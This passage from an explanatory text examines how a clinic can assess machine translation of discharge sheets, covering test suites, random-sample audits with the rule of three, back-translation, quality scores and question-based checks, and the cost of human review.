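A well-chosen test case is little use if the scoring is wrong. The RoCS-MT test suite includes words stretched for emphasis, such as "mooooorreeee". A translator could use the ordinary word for "more" in the target language or stretch that word in the same way. Kocmi and colleagues report that the metric COMETKiwi rewarded some systems for copying the English word into the translation. Such copying could be dangerous on a discharge sheet. If a system left the English word "once" in a Spanish sentence about tablets, a patient might take eleven a day, because *once* is Spanish for eleven.

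Rules written for each case help, but the program that applies them can also make mistakes. The *Last Translation Benchmark* accepted a human translation only if it passed the rules for its case when Gemini 3.1 Pro applied them. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite applied the rules, only 90% of the human translations passed. Someone who reads the language should therefore check the failures and a sample of the passes before anyone acts on the results.

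Publishing a test suite also risks letting it into training data, which can inflate later scores. WMT makes the source texts of every suite public, and some authors publish the reference translations too. *KUEST*, the 2026 suite of Korean game text, is available online with each English sentence next to its Korean reference. Pairing source and reference in this way inflated scores most in Kocyigit and colleagues' contamination experiment. Suite authors who want to reuse a suite should keep the references private or write new sentences of the same difficulty each year.

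### A suite for the clinic

The clinic can keep its test suite private, since nobody else needs to see it. The staff already know which mistakes would hurt patients, so they could begin with errors in doses, negation and dates, and mix-ups of left and right. They would write about 50 sentences for each kind, in the style of their own sheets.

| Kind of error | English sentence | Question about the translation | Correct answer |
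|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Take half a tablet (2.5 mg) once a day. | How much should the patient take, and how often? | Half a tablet, 2.5 mg, one time a day |
| Negation | Do not take ibuprofen unless your doctor tells you to. | When may the patient take ibuprofen? | Only if the doctor says so |
| Laterality | Keep your weight off your left leg. You can stand on your right leg. | Which leg should the patient rest? | The left |
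| Date | Your next appointment is on 04/03/2027 at 8 am. | When should the patient come back? | The day the clinic meant, in the morning |

The pharmacist should answer each question from the translation alone, before she sees the English. Otherwise, she might read the intended meaning into an ambiguous sentence. The question about the date can't be answered unless the system's input shows whether the clinic writes the day or the month first. If translations of the date vary, the staff learn to write "4 March" on their sheets, which takes no extra effort and also helps English-speaking patients.

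Some of the test sentences should come in pairs with opposite meanings, such as "Do not stop taking the tablets when you feel better" and "You can stop taking the tablets when you feel better". A system that always produced the usual medical warning would get the first right by luck and the second wrong. The staff should also put some of the sentences inside complete sheets, because a system may translate a sentence differently in context. They could add texts the system might refuse to translate, such as advice about overdoses or self-harm, and ask the pharmacist whether the output contains only a translation. A language model's output can change from one run to the next, so the most dangerous cases are worth running several times.

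At half a minute each, 200 sentences would take the pharmacist less than two hours, compared with more than 33 hours for 200 whole sheets at ten minutes each. She should report the failures by kind. Even one reversed instruction among the 50 negation sentences would be reason not to use the system on such sentences until someone had fixed it. A perfect result would be encouraging but far from proof, because a system that failed on 6% of sentences like these would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 50 right.

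The clinic also can't use the suite to estimate how many of its 10,000 sheets a year contain a critical error, because the staff wrote the sentences to be difficult and covered only the problems they thought of. For that, somebody has to keep checking the sheets patients receive, and each new kind of error they find can become another case in the suite.

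## Building a track record from translations in use

In the summer of 2023, a reporter for the Chinese-language publication Sing Tao Daily clicked "Translate" on the website of New York's Department of City Planning. The Chinese version included the phrase "Building a City Together with the Communist Party of China" because Google Translate had rendered CPC, the initials of the City Planning Commission, as "Communist Party of China" at every mention. Gothamist's *Google Translate blamed for linking NYC agency with 'Communist Party of China'* (2023) reports that "Contact DHS", meaning the Department of Homeless Services, became "Contact Department of Homeland Security". That translation might have made a homeless immigrant afraid to call.

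Officials quickly corrected the page by hand and said such errors were extremely rare. A spokesman said it was "the first time anybody who I work with" had come across one. City agencies had used Google Translate for 15 years by then, so the officials' account sounds like a long record with almost no errors.

But the department had collected very little evidence about the accuracy of its machine translations. Under the NYC Department of City Planning's *Language Access Plan* (2021), Google Translate handled nearly all the text on the website. The department planned to count page views for online documents, and it relied on complaints and staff feedback to learn of problems. Its 25 staff volunteers, who spoke 11 languages between them, proofread the translations it bought from a professional company. The plan describes no such check of Google's output, though a volunteer who read Chinese could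 have found the CPC error by looking at one page.

Complaints are a poor substitute for a check like this. The Mayor's Office of Immigrant Affairs' *Local Law 30 report* lists no language complaints against the department between July 2023 and June 2024. The report defines a complaint as a claim that a language barrier kept someone from information or services. People who read a fluent but wrong page usually think they have received the information, so they have no reason to complain.

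Some organisations make errors easier to report. CCC, a New York charity, translates most of its content with DeepL and gives readers a form for pointing out mistakes. This is worth doing, because each report can lead to a correction. But the number of reports says little about the number of errors. Suppose 50 of the clinic's sheets a year contain a critical error, and each affected patient has a 2% chance of noticing it and telling the clinic. The probability that the clinic hears nothing all year is

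0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

### Checking a random sample

The clinic can build a real track record from the sheets it sends out:

1. The staff save every translation with its English original, the date, the language, the ward and the model version.
2. Each week, a computer picks some of the new sheets at random.
3. A pharmacist who reads both languages well compares each of these sheets with the English and logs every critical error.
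4. The staff keep a separate count for each language and each kind of text.
5. When the system changes, they start new counts.

The computer should choose which sheets to check, because a nurse might pick short, tidy ones or ones that already worried her. The pharmacist should check each chosen sheet within a day or two, so that if she finds a wrong dose, the clinic can phone the patient.

She should write down specific errors, not just grade each sheet's overall quality. In *Rethinking LQE Metrics*, Pantcheva compared reviewers' error counts with their overall ratings and found that reviewers were less sensitive to errors in smaller samples. A discharge sheet is a small sample, so a pharmacist might rate one "good" despite a missing "not".

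Translation companies already judge large jobs by checking a sample. *Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)* (2021) explains that checking everything is too slow and costly, so the question is how large the sample has to be.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the pharmacist checks n sheets and finds no critical errors. If a fraction p of all the clinic's sheets contain one, the probability of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The clinic wants to know how high p could be before a clean sample became very unlikely. Statisticians commonly set the limit at 5%, which gives

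(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Surgeons have the same problem as the clinic when they report a series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged them to use the rule whenever they read of a zero complication rate in a series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can rule out only rates above about 5%.

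The table applies the rule to a clinic that sends out 10,000 sheets a year and whose pharmacist takes ten minutes to check each one.

| Sheets checked, with no critical errors | Upper limit on the error rate | Dangerous sheets a year at that rate | Pharmacist's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 500 hours |

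A hundred clean sheets would probably satisfy most managers, but they are weak evidence. If one sheet in 200 contained a critical error, the clinic would send out 50 dangerous sheets a year. The probability that a sample of 100 contained none of them is

0.995^100 ≈ 0.61

The 95% confidence that usually accompanies the rule of three means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean sample of size n would turn up less than one time in twenty. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/n.

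The limit also applies only to the kind of sheet that was checked. Suppose the clinic starts translating into more languages and collects 3,000 clean checks, 2,700 in Spanish and 300 in Russian. It can't claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for Russian, because 300 checks support a limit of only 1 in 100. The rule also assumes that each sheet is an independent test. If 100 sheets all came from one template for sprained ankles, the pharmacist would learn little more from checking all of them than from checking a few.

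Suppose instead that she checks 200 sheets and finds one critical error. The best estimate of the rate is 0.5%, or 50 sheets a year. To calculate the upper limit, the clinic has to include the probability of finding exactly one error as well as none, which changes the 3 in the rule to about 4.7. The rate could therefore be as high as 2.4%, or about 240 sheets a year.

### Errors the pharmacist misses

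So far the arithmetic has assumed a perfect pharmacist. If she misses one critical error in five, she finds only 0.8p errors per sheet on average, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(0.8n) = 3.75/n

After 3,000 clean checks, the clinic could then claim only that the rate was below about 1 in 800. It would need 3,750 to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. For the system that makes a critical error in one sheet in 200, the chance that she reports 100 clean sheets rises from 61% to 67%.

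This correction is fairly small, and a larger sample can make up for it. The bigger danger is a kind of error that she always misses, perhaps because she misreads an abbreviation the same way the system does. She would not find it even if she checked every sheet the clinic ever sent.

The clinic can plant errors to estimate what share the pharmacist misses. Someone else who reads the language could reverse an instruction or change a dose in 20 sheets and mix them in with the rest, making sure no altered copy reaches a patient. If the pharmacist finds 16, she has missed one in five. With only 20 sheets this is a rough estimate, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

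Another method is to have two pharmacists check the same sheets separately. Suppose one finds 8 critical errors, the other finds 6, and 4 of these are the same. The second pharmacist found half of the first one's errors, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of

(8 × 6) / 4 = 12

Together the two pharmacists found 10 different errors, so about two of an estimated 12 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. It works only if the pharmacists' mistakes are independent. If both tend to overlook the same subtle errors, the true total is higher than 12.

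### Corrections as a record

In post-editing, a person corrects machine output. If the clinic already pays a translator to post-edit some of its sheets, it is paying for verification and could build a track record from the corrections at little extra cost. The translator's software would need to save the machine's draft as well as the final version.

Counting changed words would be misleading, though, because restoring a missing "not" may change one word, while improving a stiff but accurate sentence may change ten. The clinic should ask the translator to mark each correction that fixes a critical error. It also needs to know which sentences the translator compared with the English. A sentence without corrections may be right, or the translator may have skipped it to meet a deadline.

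The post-edited sheets are also unlikely to be typical, because the clinic would presumably send the translator its most complicated or dangerous ones. The error rate in the log would therefore probably be higher than the rate on the other sheets. The clinic could solve this by adding a few randomly chosen sheets to the translator's work each week and counting them separately.

The same approach works for human translations. New York's planning department bought translations of more than 50 summaries over three years, and its volunteers proofread them when they knew the language. A list of their corrections would have given the department a small track record for the translation company, which would have been much better evidence than the company's reputation.

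### When the system changes

In June 2019, Google Translate translated the English sentence "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into Chinese with "happy" instead of "sad". *Hong Kongers alarmed by Google translation gaffe* reports that journalists at the news agency AFP got the wrong translation on a Friday morning and a correct one an hour later. This welcome correction shows how quickly a provider can change a public service, and someone translating an unrelated text that morning would probably not have noticed the change.

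Changes like this are a serious problem for a slow audit. If the pharmacist checks ten sheets a week, she will need almost six years to reach 3,000. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, she will have checked only 260 sheets before the clinic has to start a new count. Even if all 260 were clean, the clinic could rule out only rates above about 1.2%, so at that pace it could never show that the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

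The clinic should therefore ask the vendor to keep it on a fixed version and warn it before any change. If the vendor refuses, the staff can watch for changes themselves, even though they can't read the translations. Each week they could send the same 50 old sheets through the system and have a computer compare the output with last week's. A language model may word a translation differently each time, so they would first need to learn how much variation is normal. If the variation suddenly jumped, they would have reason to question the vendor, rerun the clinic's test suite and start new counts. This method could miss a change that affected only kinds of sentences that aren't in the 50 sheets.

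The clinic can still treat the old results as some evidence of how carefully the vendor works, but it shouldn't add 2,000 clean checks of the old model to 100 of the new one and report 2,100.

Sometimes an organisation can't tell which translation system its readers use. The planning department noted in 2021 that Google no longer supported the translation tool on its website, but was reassured that the major browsers had their own. Two people who opened the same page in different browsers could then read translations from different systems. The department could check both, but it would need a separate count for each.

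### Good experiences with unimportant texts

Many people already have an informal record of machine translation from their own use. Vieira and colleagues surveyed 1,200 UK residents in July 2019, in a sample that matched the national population by age, sex and ethnicity. Of the 911 who had used machine translation, 80% had used it for leisure, 28% at work, and only 2% in a serious situation, such as at a hospital or police station. Among all 911 users, 93% were satisfied or very satisfied, and 77% thought using it carried no risk.

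Their satisfaction was reasonable, since most of them wanted only a rough idea of what something meant, such as a friend's post in Portuguese. But the survey measured whether people liked the translations, and few of them could have checked the results thoroughly. It is poor evidence that the systems were accurate, especially about medicines.

Some people had nevertheless acted on this confidence in serious work. One respondent had used Google Translate to explain medication to a Polish-speaking hospital patient and ask about her pain, and a border force officer had used it on the job. Both said there were no risks. These systems have improved a great deal since 2019, but it is hard to say whether users have become more careful. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) observes that researchers still know little about how non-experts use machine translation.

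People can go from unimportant to important uses within a single conversation. In Vieira's later survey of British professionals, a food service assistant described using translation apps to take patients' meal orders and to find out whether they had allergies. An app that has handled a hundred lunch orders without trouble may have translated very few sentences like "I can't eat anything cooked in peanut oil", and a mistake in one of those could kill the patient.

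Checking translations of unimportant texts has some value, but more for revealing faults than for showing that the system is reliable. If the pharmacist finds that the system reverses instructions in the clinic's parking notices, the clinic has good reason to expect the same fault in its discharge sheets. Accurate parking notices are much weaker evidence that the discharge sheets are accurate, because the notices contain no doses and few words that a patient's health depends on.

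### The cost of checking

One objection is that few organisations can afford all this. The clinic uses a machine because it can't pay people to translate 10,000 sheets, and 500 hours is about a quarter of a pharmacist's working year.

New York's planning department put the cost of translating written testimony at about 20 cents a word in 2021. At that rate, human translation of a 300-word discharge sheet would cost $60, and 10,000 sheets would cost $600,000. Checking a translation should normally cost less than writing one, so $60 is a cautious estimate for checking a sheet. Checking a sample of 300 sheets would then cost at most $18,000, or 3% of the cost of having people translate all 10,000. Checking 3,000 would cost up to $180,000, or 30%, which many clinics would refuse to pay.

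The objection therefore counts strongly against trying to prove that critical errors are very rare, but only weakly against checking at all. The planning department budgeted $38,628 for language services in 2021. At 20 cents a word, checking a 500-word page would have cost at most $100 and would have been enough to expose the CPC error. Another city body, the Commission on Racial Equity, contracted a Brooklyn community centre to review Urdu translations for $355.50.

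New York has also looked for some problems without waiting for complaints. The Mayor's Office of Immigrant Affairs describes a programme, running since 2010, in which bilingual interns visit service centres posing as people who speak little English, then record the help they receive. SmartCitiesWorld's *How NYC aims to be the world's most language friendly city* reports that the office's specialists have also reviewed machine-translated content for city websites.

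Earlier evidence can make a small sample more useful. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that a cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative" by using everything already known. Suppose checks at other hospitals suggest that the clinic's system makes a critical error in either one sheet in 2,000 or one in 100, and the clinic considers both equally likely. A sample of 300 sheets would be clean 86% of the time at the lower rate and 5% of the time at the higher one. If the sample is clean, Bayes' rule gives

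P(higher rate | clean sample) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.86) ≈ 0.05

The clinic could then expect about ten dangerous sheets a year, whereas the rule of three alone would allow for up to 100. But the lower figure depends entirely on the earlier evidence. If the clinic thought the lower rate likely because the translations read well or the vendor's brochure was impressive, its estimate would rest mostly on an unsupported assumption.

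Hospitals could also share the work of checking translations. If ten of them used the same version of a system to translate similar sheets into the same language, each could check 300 and together they would have 3,000 results. They would need to agree on what counts as a critical error and publish their failures as well as their successes. A vendor could organise this, but it would have a reason to leave out the hospitals with the worst results.

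None of this helps much with languages that the clinic rarely needs. If it sends out only 50 sheets a year in Dinka, collecting 300 would take six years, and the system would almost certainly change by then. Paying a person to translate all 50 would cost about $3,000 a year at New York's price, so the clinic would do better to hire a translator, if it can find one.

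## Checking one translation without knowing the language

Suppose the pharmacist's checks suggest that one in 200 of the clinic's sheets contains a critical error. The pharmacist has gone home, and a nurse who reads only English is about to hand a sheet to a patient. She can be fairly confident that it is safe, but she can't tell whether it is one of the sheets with a critical error.

Clinicians sometimes have to judge a translation in a language they don't know. For *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022), Deng, Mehandru and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians in the United States. One family doctor had used Google Translate "out of sheer desperation" at six in the morning, when no interpreter was available. A surgeon used it only for Spanish, because she knew enough Spanish to tell whether the result was right.

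The checks a person can make depend on which text they can read. The nurse can read the English, so she can have the translation translated back into English and compare the result with the original. The patient can read only the translation, and his simplest check is whether it sounds odd.

### Reading for fluency

Odd wording is a warning sign, but smooth wording can lead readers to trust a translation that is wrong. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news passages. After each one, participants rated their trust in the system, then saw a human translation and rated their trust again. The first three translations and the last were good. The fourth was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but misleading for the third.

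Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation, then recovered as soon as participants saw another good one. Trust fell by only 0.21 after the misleading translation, even though participants had just seen a human translation that contradicted it. That drop was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation.

The participants may not have noticed the contradiction. Martindale and Carpuat checked that they understood the machine translation but didn't check that they understood the human one. The study also used only one misleading passage, from a system entered in WMT's 2016 test. The study is better evidence that people react strongly to clumsy wording than that they don't mind being misled.

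The museum study by Xiao and colleagues made the consequences clearer. In it, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find a lost item. They read four of her messages in Spanish and English, chose which of two pictures matched each message, and learned whether they were right. One message, "Había varias pantallas chicas", means "There were several small screens". But the English version was "There were several girls in glasses", and one of the pictures showed a girl in glasses.

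The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error and chose just as accurately when the translation was misleading. The 353 with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes of meaning, and misleading translations made their choices less accurate. The 63 with no Spanish did not reliably notice even clumsy English, such as "I looked at the children's bros in the library room". This is surprising and may partly reflect how few of them saw clumsy English, since the group was small and each visitor saw only one kind of error.

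Visitors were no less confident when the translation was wrong. Xiao and colleagues concluded that many people who didn't know Spanish relied on translations because they didn't know what else to do, not because they thought the translations were right. Visitors who lost points because of a misleading translation more often reported comparing the two texts, but without good Spanish this didn't help them.

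Some people test a translation tool on something they already know. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) describes users of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu who tried its translation feature on codes and symbols. They could easily check the answers, but decoding them correctly is poor evidence that the feature can translate a discharge sheet.

### Translating it back

Back-translation means translating the output back into the source language so that a reader of that language can compare it with the original. The nurse pastes in the Spanish sheet, asks for English, and looks for differences. If the system turned "do not stop" into "stop", the same error will probably appear in the new English text.

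Deng and colleagues describe how Google Translate turned an instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" until the patient could speak to a kidney doctor into Chinese that told the patient to keep taking it. In a hospital, "holding" a medicine means stopping it for now. A back-translation would probably have read "keep taking", and a nurse would have seen the problem.

Now suppose the clinic's system makes a different mistake with the same word:

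1. The nurse writes "Hold your medicine until you speak to your doctor."
2. The system produces "Sostenga su medicina hasta que hable con su médico", which tells the patient to hold the medicine the way one holds a cup.
3. The system translates this back as "Hold your medicine until you speak to your doctor."

The nurse gets her own sentence back, word for word, and reads "hold" in the hospital sense of "stop taking". But the translation doesn't tell the patient to stop taking anything. The back-translation is accurate, but it doesn't reveal the error because the English word has both meanings. The nurse could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "Stop taking your medicine until you speak to your doctor".

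*Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) reports a case where translating back hid an error. The online service Babelfish translated "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", then back into "tit for tat".

Back-translation can also introduce errors. Somers put "Select this link to look at our home page" through Babelfish and got "Selezioni questo collegamento per guardare il nostro Home Page", which is acceptable Italian apart from a possible gender mistake. Babelfish then translated this back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Someone who knew no Italian would have rejected a good translation because of errors made in translating it back.

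Somers also tested whether back-translation could at least identify the better system. He sent four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free online services and back. The BLEU scores of the translations and back-translations were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). A second automatic measure gave a correlation of 0.61, which he still considered too weak to be useful. One reason for the weak correlations was that systems of that period translated word for word when a sentence was too hard for them. The result was bad, but translating it back word for word recovered many of the original words.

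Current systems rarely fail in that way, and round-trip translation has become a better test of whole systems. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of farm machinery manuals, reports in its summary of research that round-trip scores that compare meaning correlate well with human ratings of systems. The correlation is still weak for single sentences, which are what the nurse cares about. The paper also warns that the system translating back can recover the original content from a wrong translation and so make it look right. A language model might do this by turning a strange sentence into a sensible one.

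A nurse using a chatbot should therefore start a new conversation to translate the text back into English. Otherwise her original English is still in the model's context, and the model may simply copy it. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests language models on round trips through 29 languages, requests the translation back separately and without context for this kind of test. It still can't fully separate the quality of the first translation from the quality of the translation back.

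People find back-translation reassuring whether or not it helps them. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to use machine translation to write web-form messages, such as a special request to a hotel, in Czech or Estonian. Participants could reword their English as often as they liked, and the software randomly varied which aids they saw. Back-translation raised their confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly affect the quality of the finished messages, as judged by native speakers. Across the experiment, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14.

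Some participants used the aids to fix mistakes. One wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech translation used the word for an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" solved the problem. But when participants with only back-translation revised a message, the translation matched their new English better by 0.33 points, while the new English matched the message they were supposed to send less well by 0.24 points. A nurse who keeps simplifying an instruction until the back-translation looks right could leave out part of the instruction.

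### Comparing several systems

The nurse could also translate the sheet with two or three systems and look for disagreements. This is easiest for someone who reads the target language. A museum visitor who saw "girls in glasses" from one system and "small screens" from another would know that at least one was wrong. The nurse can't read Spanish, so she would have to back-translate each version or ask a program to list the differences in meaning.

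Many differences between translations will be harmless, because good translators also choose different words. Agreement is harder to interpret, because systems can make the same mistake. Google Translate, Gemini and GPT did so with the male nurses in the *Last Translation Benchmark*.

Even checks that work differently can miss the same errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested two checks on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. One was back-translation, and the other combined a measure of how unfamiliar the source passage was with a comparison against peer translations. Each check flagged the riskiest 20% of translations. Back-translation caught 139 of the roughly 207 major errors and the other check caught 147, but both caught 128 of the same errors.

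Together the checks therefore caught 158 errors and missed about 49. If they had been independent, they would have missed only about

207 × (68/207) × (60/207) ≈ 20

The sample contained an unusually large number of risky passages, so these catch rates don't apply to ordinary text.

### Quality scores and highlighted errors

Quality estimation, which scores a translation without comparing it to a reference translation, can give the nurse a number for her sheet. But *Translation in the Hands of Many* notes that lay users find numerical scores hard to interpret.

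Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, turned scores from COMET-QE into written messages. COMET-QE, a program from the COMET family, gives each translation a score between −1 and 1. A score of at least 0.101 produced a message that the meaning was consistent with the source. A score below 0.072 produced a message that the translation missed significant parts, and scores in between produced a message that most of the meaning was there. A drop of about 0.03 could therefore move a translation from the best message to the worst.

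The researchers recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They first did this without help, and then 30 of them repeated the task with the quality labels and 35 with back-translations, also by Google. Three bilingual physicians had already agreed which translations were adequate and how dangerous the errors were.

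The main measure gave credit for confidence only when the decision was right. With S sentences and a confidence of c for each, a physician's score was

(1/S) × Σ (± c/5)

with a plus for each right decision and a minus for each wrong one. The average rose significantly with quality labels, from 11.2 to 19.6 out of a possible 100. With back-translation it barely moved, from 7.9 to 8.6. Judged by this measure alone, the labels were clearly more useful.

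The results for dangerous sentences were very different. The table shows the percentage of physicians who made the right decision about some of them.

| Sentence | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee." | High | 91% | 37% |
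| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

The labels explain much of this. Of the nine translations that carried a moderate, high or life-threatening risk, COMET-QE gave only two its worst label. It rated five as keeping most of the meaning and two as fully consistent with the source. Physicians who believed the labels would have handed over several dangerous translations.

Physicians were better at spotting bad translations with back-translation, but better at confirming good ones with the labels. Clumsy English in the back-translations probably made them suspicious of translations that were fine. That extra suspicion would be reasonable in the experiment, where 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate, but it is harder to justify in a clinic where errors are rare.

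Suppose one sentence in 1,000 on the clinic's sheets contains a critical error, and a nurse using back-translation rejects 90% of those sentences and 10% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 sentences, she would reject 9 of the 10 with critical errors, along with 999 good ones. The remaining sentences would be much safer, with one critical error among nearly 9,000. But if each sheet has 20 sentences, about 88% of the sheets would contain at least one rejected sentence, so the nurse would soon either ask for help with nearly every patient or ignore her own doubts.

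Some programs highlight words that may be mistranslated. Highlights in the Spanish text are little use to someone who reads no Spanish, so Zouhar and colleagues traced the flagged words back to the English and marked the corresponding words in red. Participants didn't find this useful, and the program was poor at finding errors. It relied on the probability the translation system had assigned to each word, but a system can assign a high probability to a wrong number or name, the kind of error the clinic fears.

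### Asking the same questions of both texts

A nurse comparing two versions of a whole sheet may skim past a changed dose. Questions direct her attention to one fact at a time. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, automated this idea for people who can read only the source:

1. A language model lists the facts in a source sentence, and another program discards any that the sentence contradicts.
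2. A language model writes questions about the sentence, guided by the remaining facts.
3. A translation system translates the output back into the source language.
4. A language model answers the questions twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.
5. The user compares the answers, or a program scores how similar they are.

For the clinic's sentence "Take half a tablet", a question might be "How much should the patient take?" If the answers were "half a tablet" and "a tablet", the nurse would see that the translation might double the dose.

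A similarity score can make the same difference look minor. One of the measures in AskQE, F1, combines precision (the share of words in the second answer that also appear in the first) with recall (the share of words in the first that also appear in the second). Here precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, so

F1 = (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

An answer that doubles the dose scores 0.8 out of 1. If the clinic uses this method, it should show staff the answers themselves.

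AskQE worked well on artificial errors in COVID-19 texts. Its average F1 score was 0.815 for translations with spelling mistakes and 0.496 for those with a changed meaning. It had difficulty with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". Real errors in biomedical translations were much harder to separate by severity. Translations in the mildest category averaged 0.736, and those with a critical error averaged 0.688.

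The researchers also used a simulated user, rather than real people, to accept or reject each biomedical translation according to its score. Decisions based on AskQE's F1 scores matched those based on professional translators' annotations 75.75% of the time. The match rate was 68.85% for a score that simply compared the back-translation with the source, and at most 63.77% for two learned metrics.

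Ki and colleagues assumed that a good system would be unlikely to hide errors when translating back into the original language. The "hold your medicine" example shows how the method fails when that assumption is wrong. The model would answer "hold it" from both the original and the back-translation when asked what the patient should do with the medicine. The method also uses only about three questions per sentence, so it can overlook an omitted detail that none of them covers.

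Clinicians already use a version of this check that doesn't require translating the text back. The clinicians Deng and colleagues interviewed often used teach-back, in which the patient explains the plan in their own words. This normally takes an interpreter when the two don't share a language, but the patient can do part of it with gestures. The nurse could ask the patient to count out tonight's tablets or point to the leg he should rest. A patient who had understood the Spanish translation of "hold" literally might show her that he was about to take the medicine.

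### Which kind of help works best

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared four kinds of help in a single experiment with 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little Spanish. Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person's review first. They then decided again with one kind of help. Bilingual annotators had judged half of the translations safe.

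The help was highlighted errors in the Spanish, a language model's written explanation of the translation's quality, a back-translation, or a table of AskQE's questions and answers. The percentages in the results table are shares of all decisions.

| Help | Right in the end | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
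| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every kind of help except highlighting significantly improved people's decisions. The question table did best, though its lead over back-translation could be due to chance. A written explanation can be fluent but wrong, just as a translation can. Explanations led more people to abandon correct decisions than any other kind of help, yet participants rated them just as helpful as back-translations and question tables.

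Even with the question table, people were wrong almost a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. In every group except the one with written explanations, people were also significantly better at recognizing safe translations than unsafe ones. The test was probably easier than real life in one respect, because the researchers had used GPT-4o to insert errors into good human translations, so each bad translation had a specific fault to find.

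All of these experiments used translation systems that are now out of date. Somers tested the free services of 2005, Martindale and Carpuat used output from 2016, and Zouhar and colleagues used neural systems from around 2019. The physicians saw Google Translate output from about 2023. A nurse using a current system would see fewer errors, so a larger share of her alarms would be false. The results about people should be less dated, since someone who knows no Chinese still can't read it.

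A recent experiment with language models supports this, although it tested a different task. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, had 306 people rate translations with the source text beside them. Some were a language model's easy-to-read versions, and others were versions the researchers had revised to keep more of the original content. Participants rated the more faithful versions higher for simple stories but showed no reliable preference for difficult literary and philosophical prose. Having the source helped only when the text was easy enough for people to use it, which is a concern for a discharge sheet that lists five drugs.

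### Errors that pass every check

Small omissions are easy to miss when the remaining sentence makes sense. Suppose the translation of "Take one tablet at night if you need it" leaves out "if you need it". The patient reads a normal instruction. The back-translation, "Take one tablet at night", shows the omission, but a nurse looking for strange English may not notice it. A question about the dose and time would get the same answer from both texts. A quality score might fall only slightly because the rest of the translation is correct.

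A wrong term can be harder to find if it makes sense. To a British nurse, "Stop taking the tablets if you feel sick" means the patient should stop if he feels nauseous. A system might produce "Deje de tomar las pastillas si se siente enfermo", which tells him to stop if he feels ill. A patient with a cold might then stop taking a medicine he needs, while one with nausea might keep taking it. The Spanish is fluent, and it translates back as "Stop taking the pills if you feel sick". A model asked when to stop would give the same answer from both English texts.

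Tone can disappear in back-translation. Spanish has a familiar and a formal word for "you", and both come back into English as "you". A letter to a grieving widow could use the familiar word, as if she were a child, and the nurse would see only polite English. Questions about facts wouldn't reveal the problem either. One clinician in Deng and colleagues' study complained that translation systems often failed to account for tone and dialect.

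Comparing systems would help with some of these errors, but only if their translations differed. Several could easily translate "sick" as "ill", since that is its most common meaning in American English. The nurse would then have a wrong instruction even though all three translations matched and their back-translations looked clean. She could have avoided the problem by writing "if you feel like vomiting", but she would have had to notice that her English was ambiguous.

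## Deciding which translations a qualified person must check

The nurse has no reliable way to tell which sheet contains the error, so the clinic has to decide in advance which sheets a qualified person will read. A check is worth its cost if

C < p × d × H

Here C is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the translation contains a critical error, d is the share of such errors the reviewer catches, and H is the average cost of the harm from one. Suppose a check costs $60, one sheet in 200 contains a critical error, and the reviewer catches four in five. The check then pays for itself if a critical error does more than $15,000 of harm on average:

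60 / (0.005 × 0.8) = 15,000

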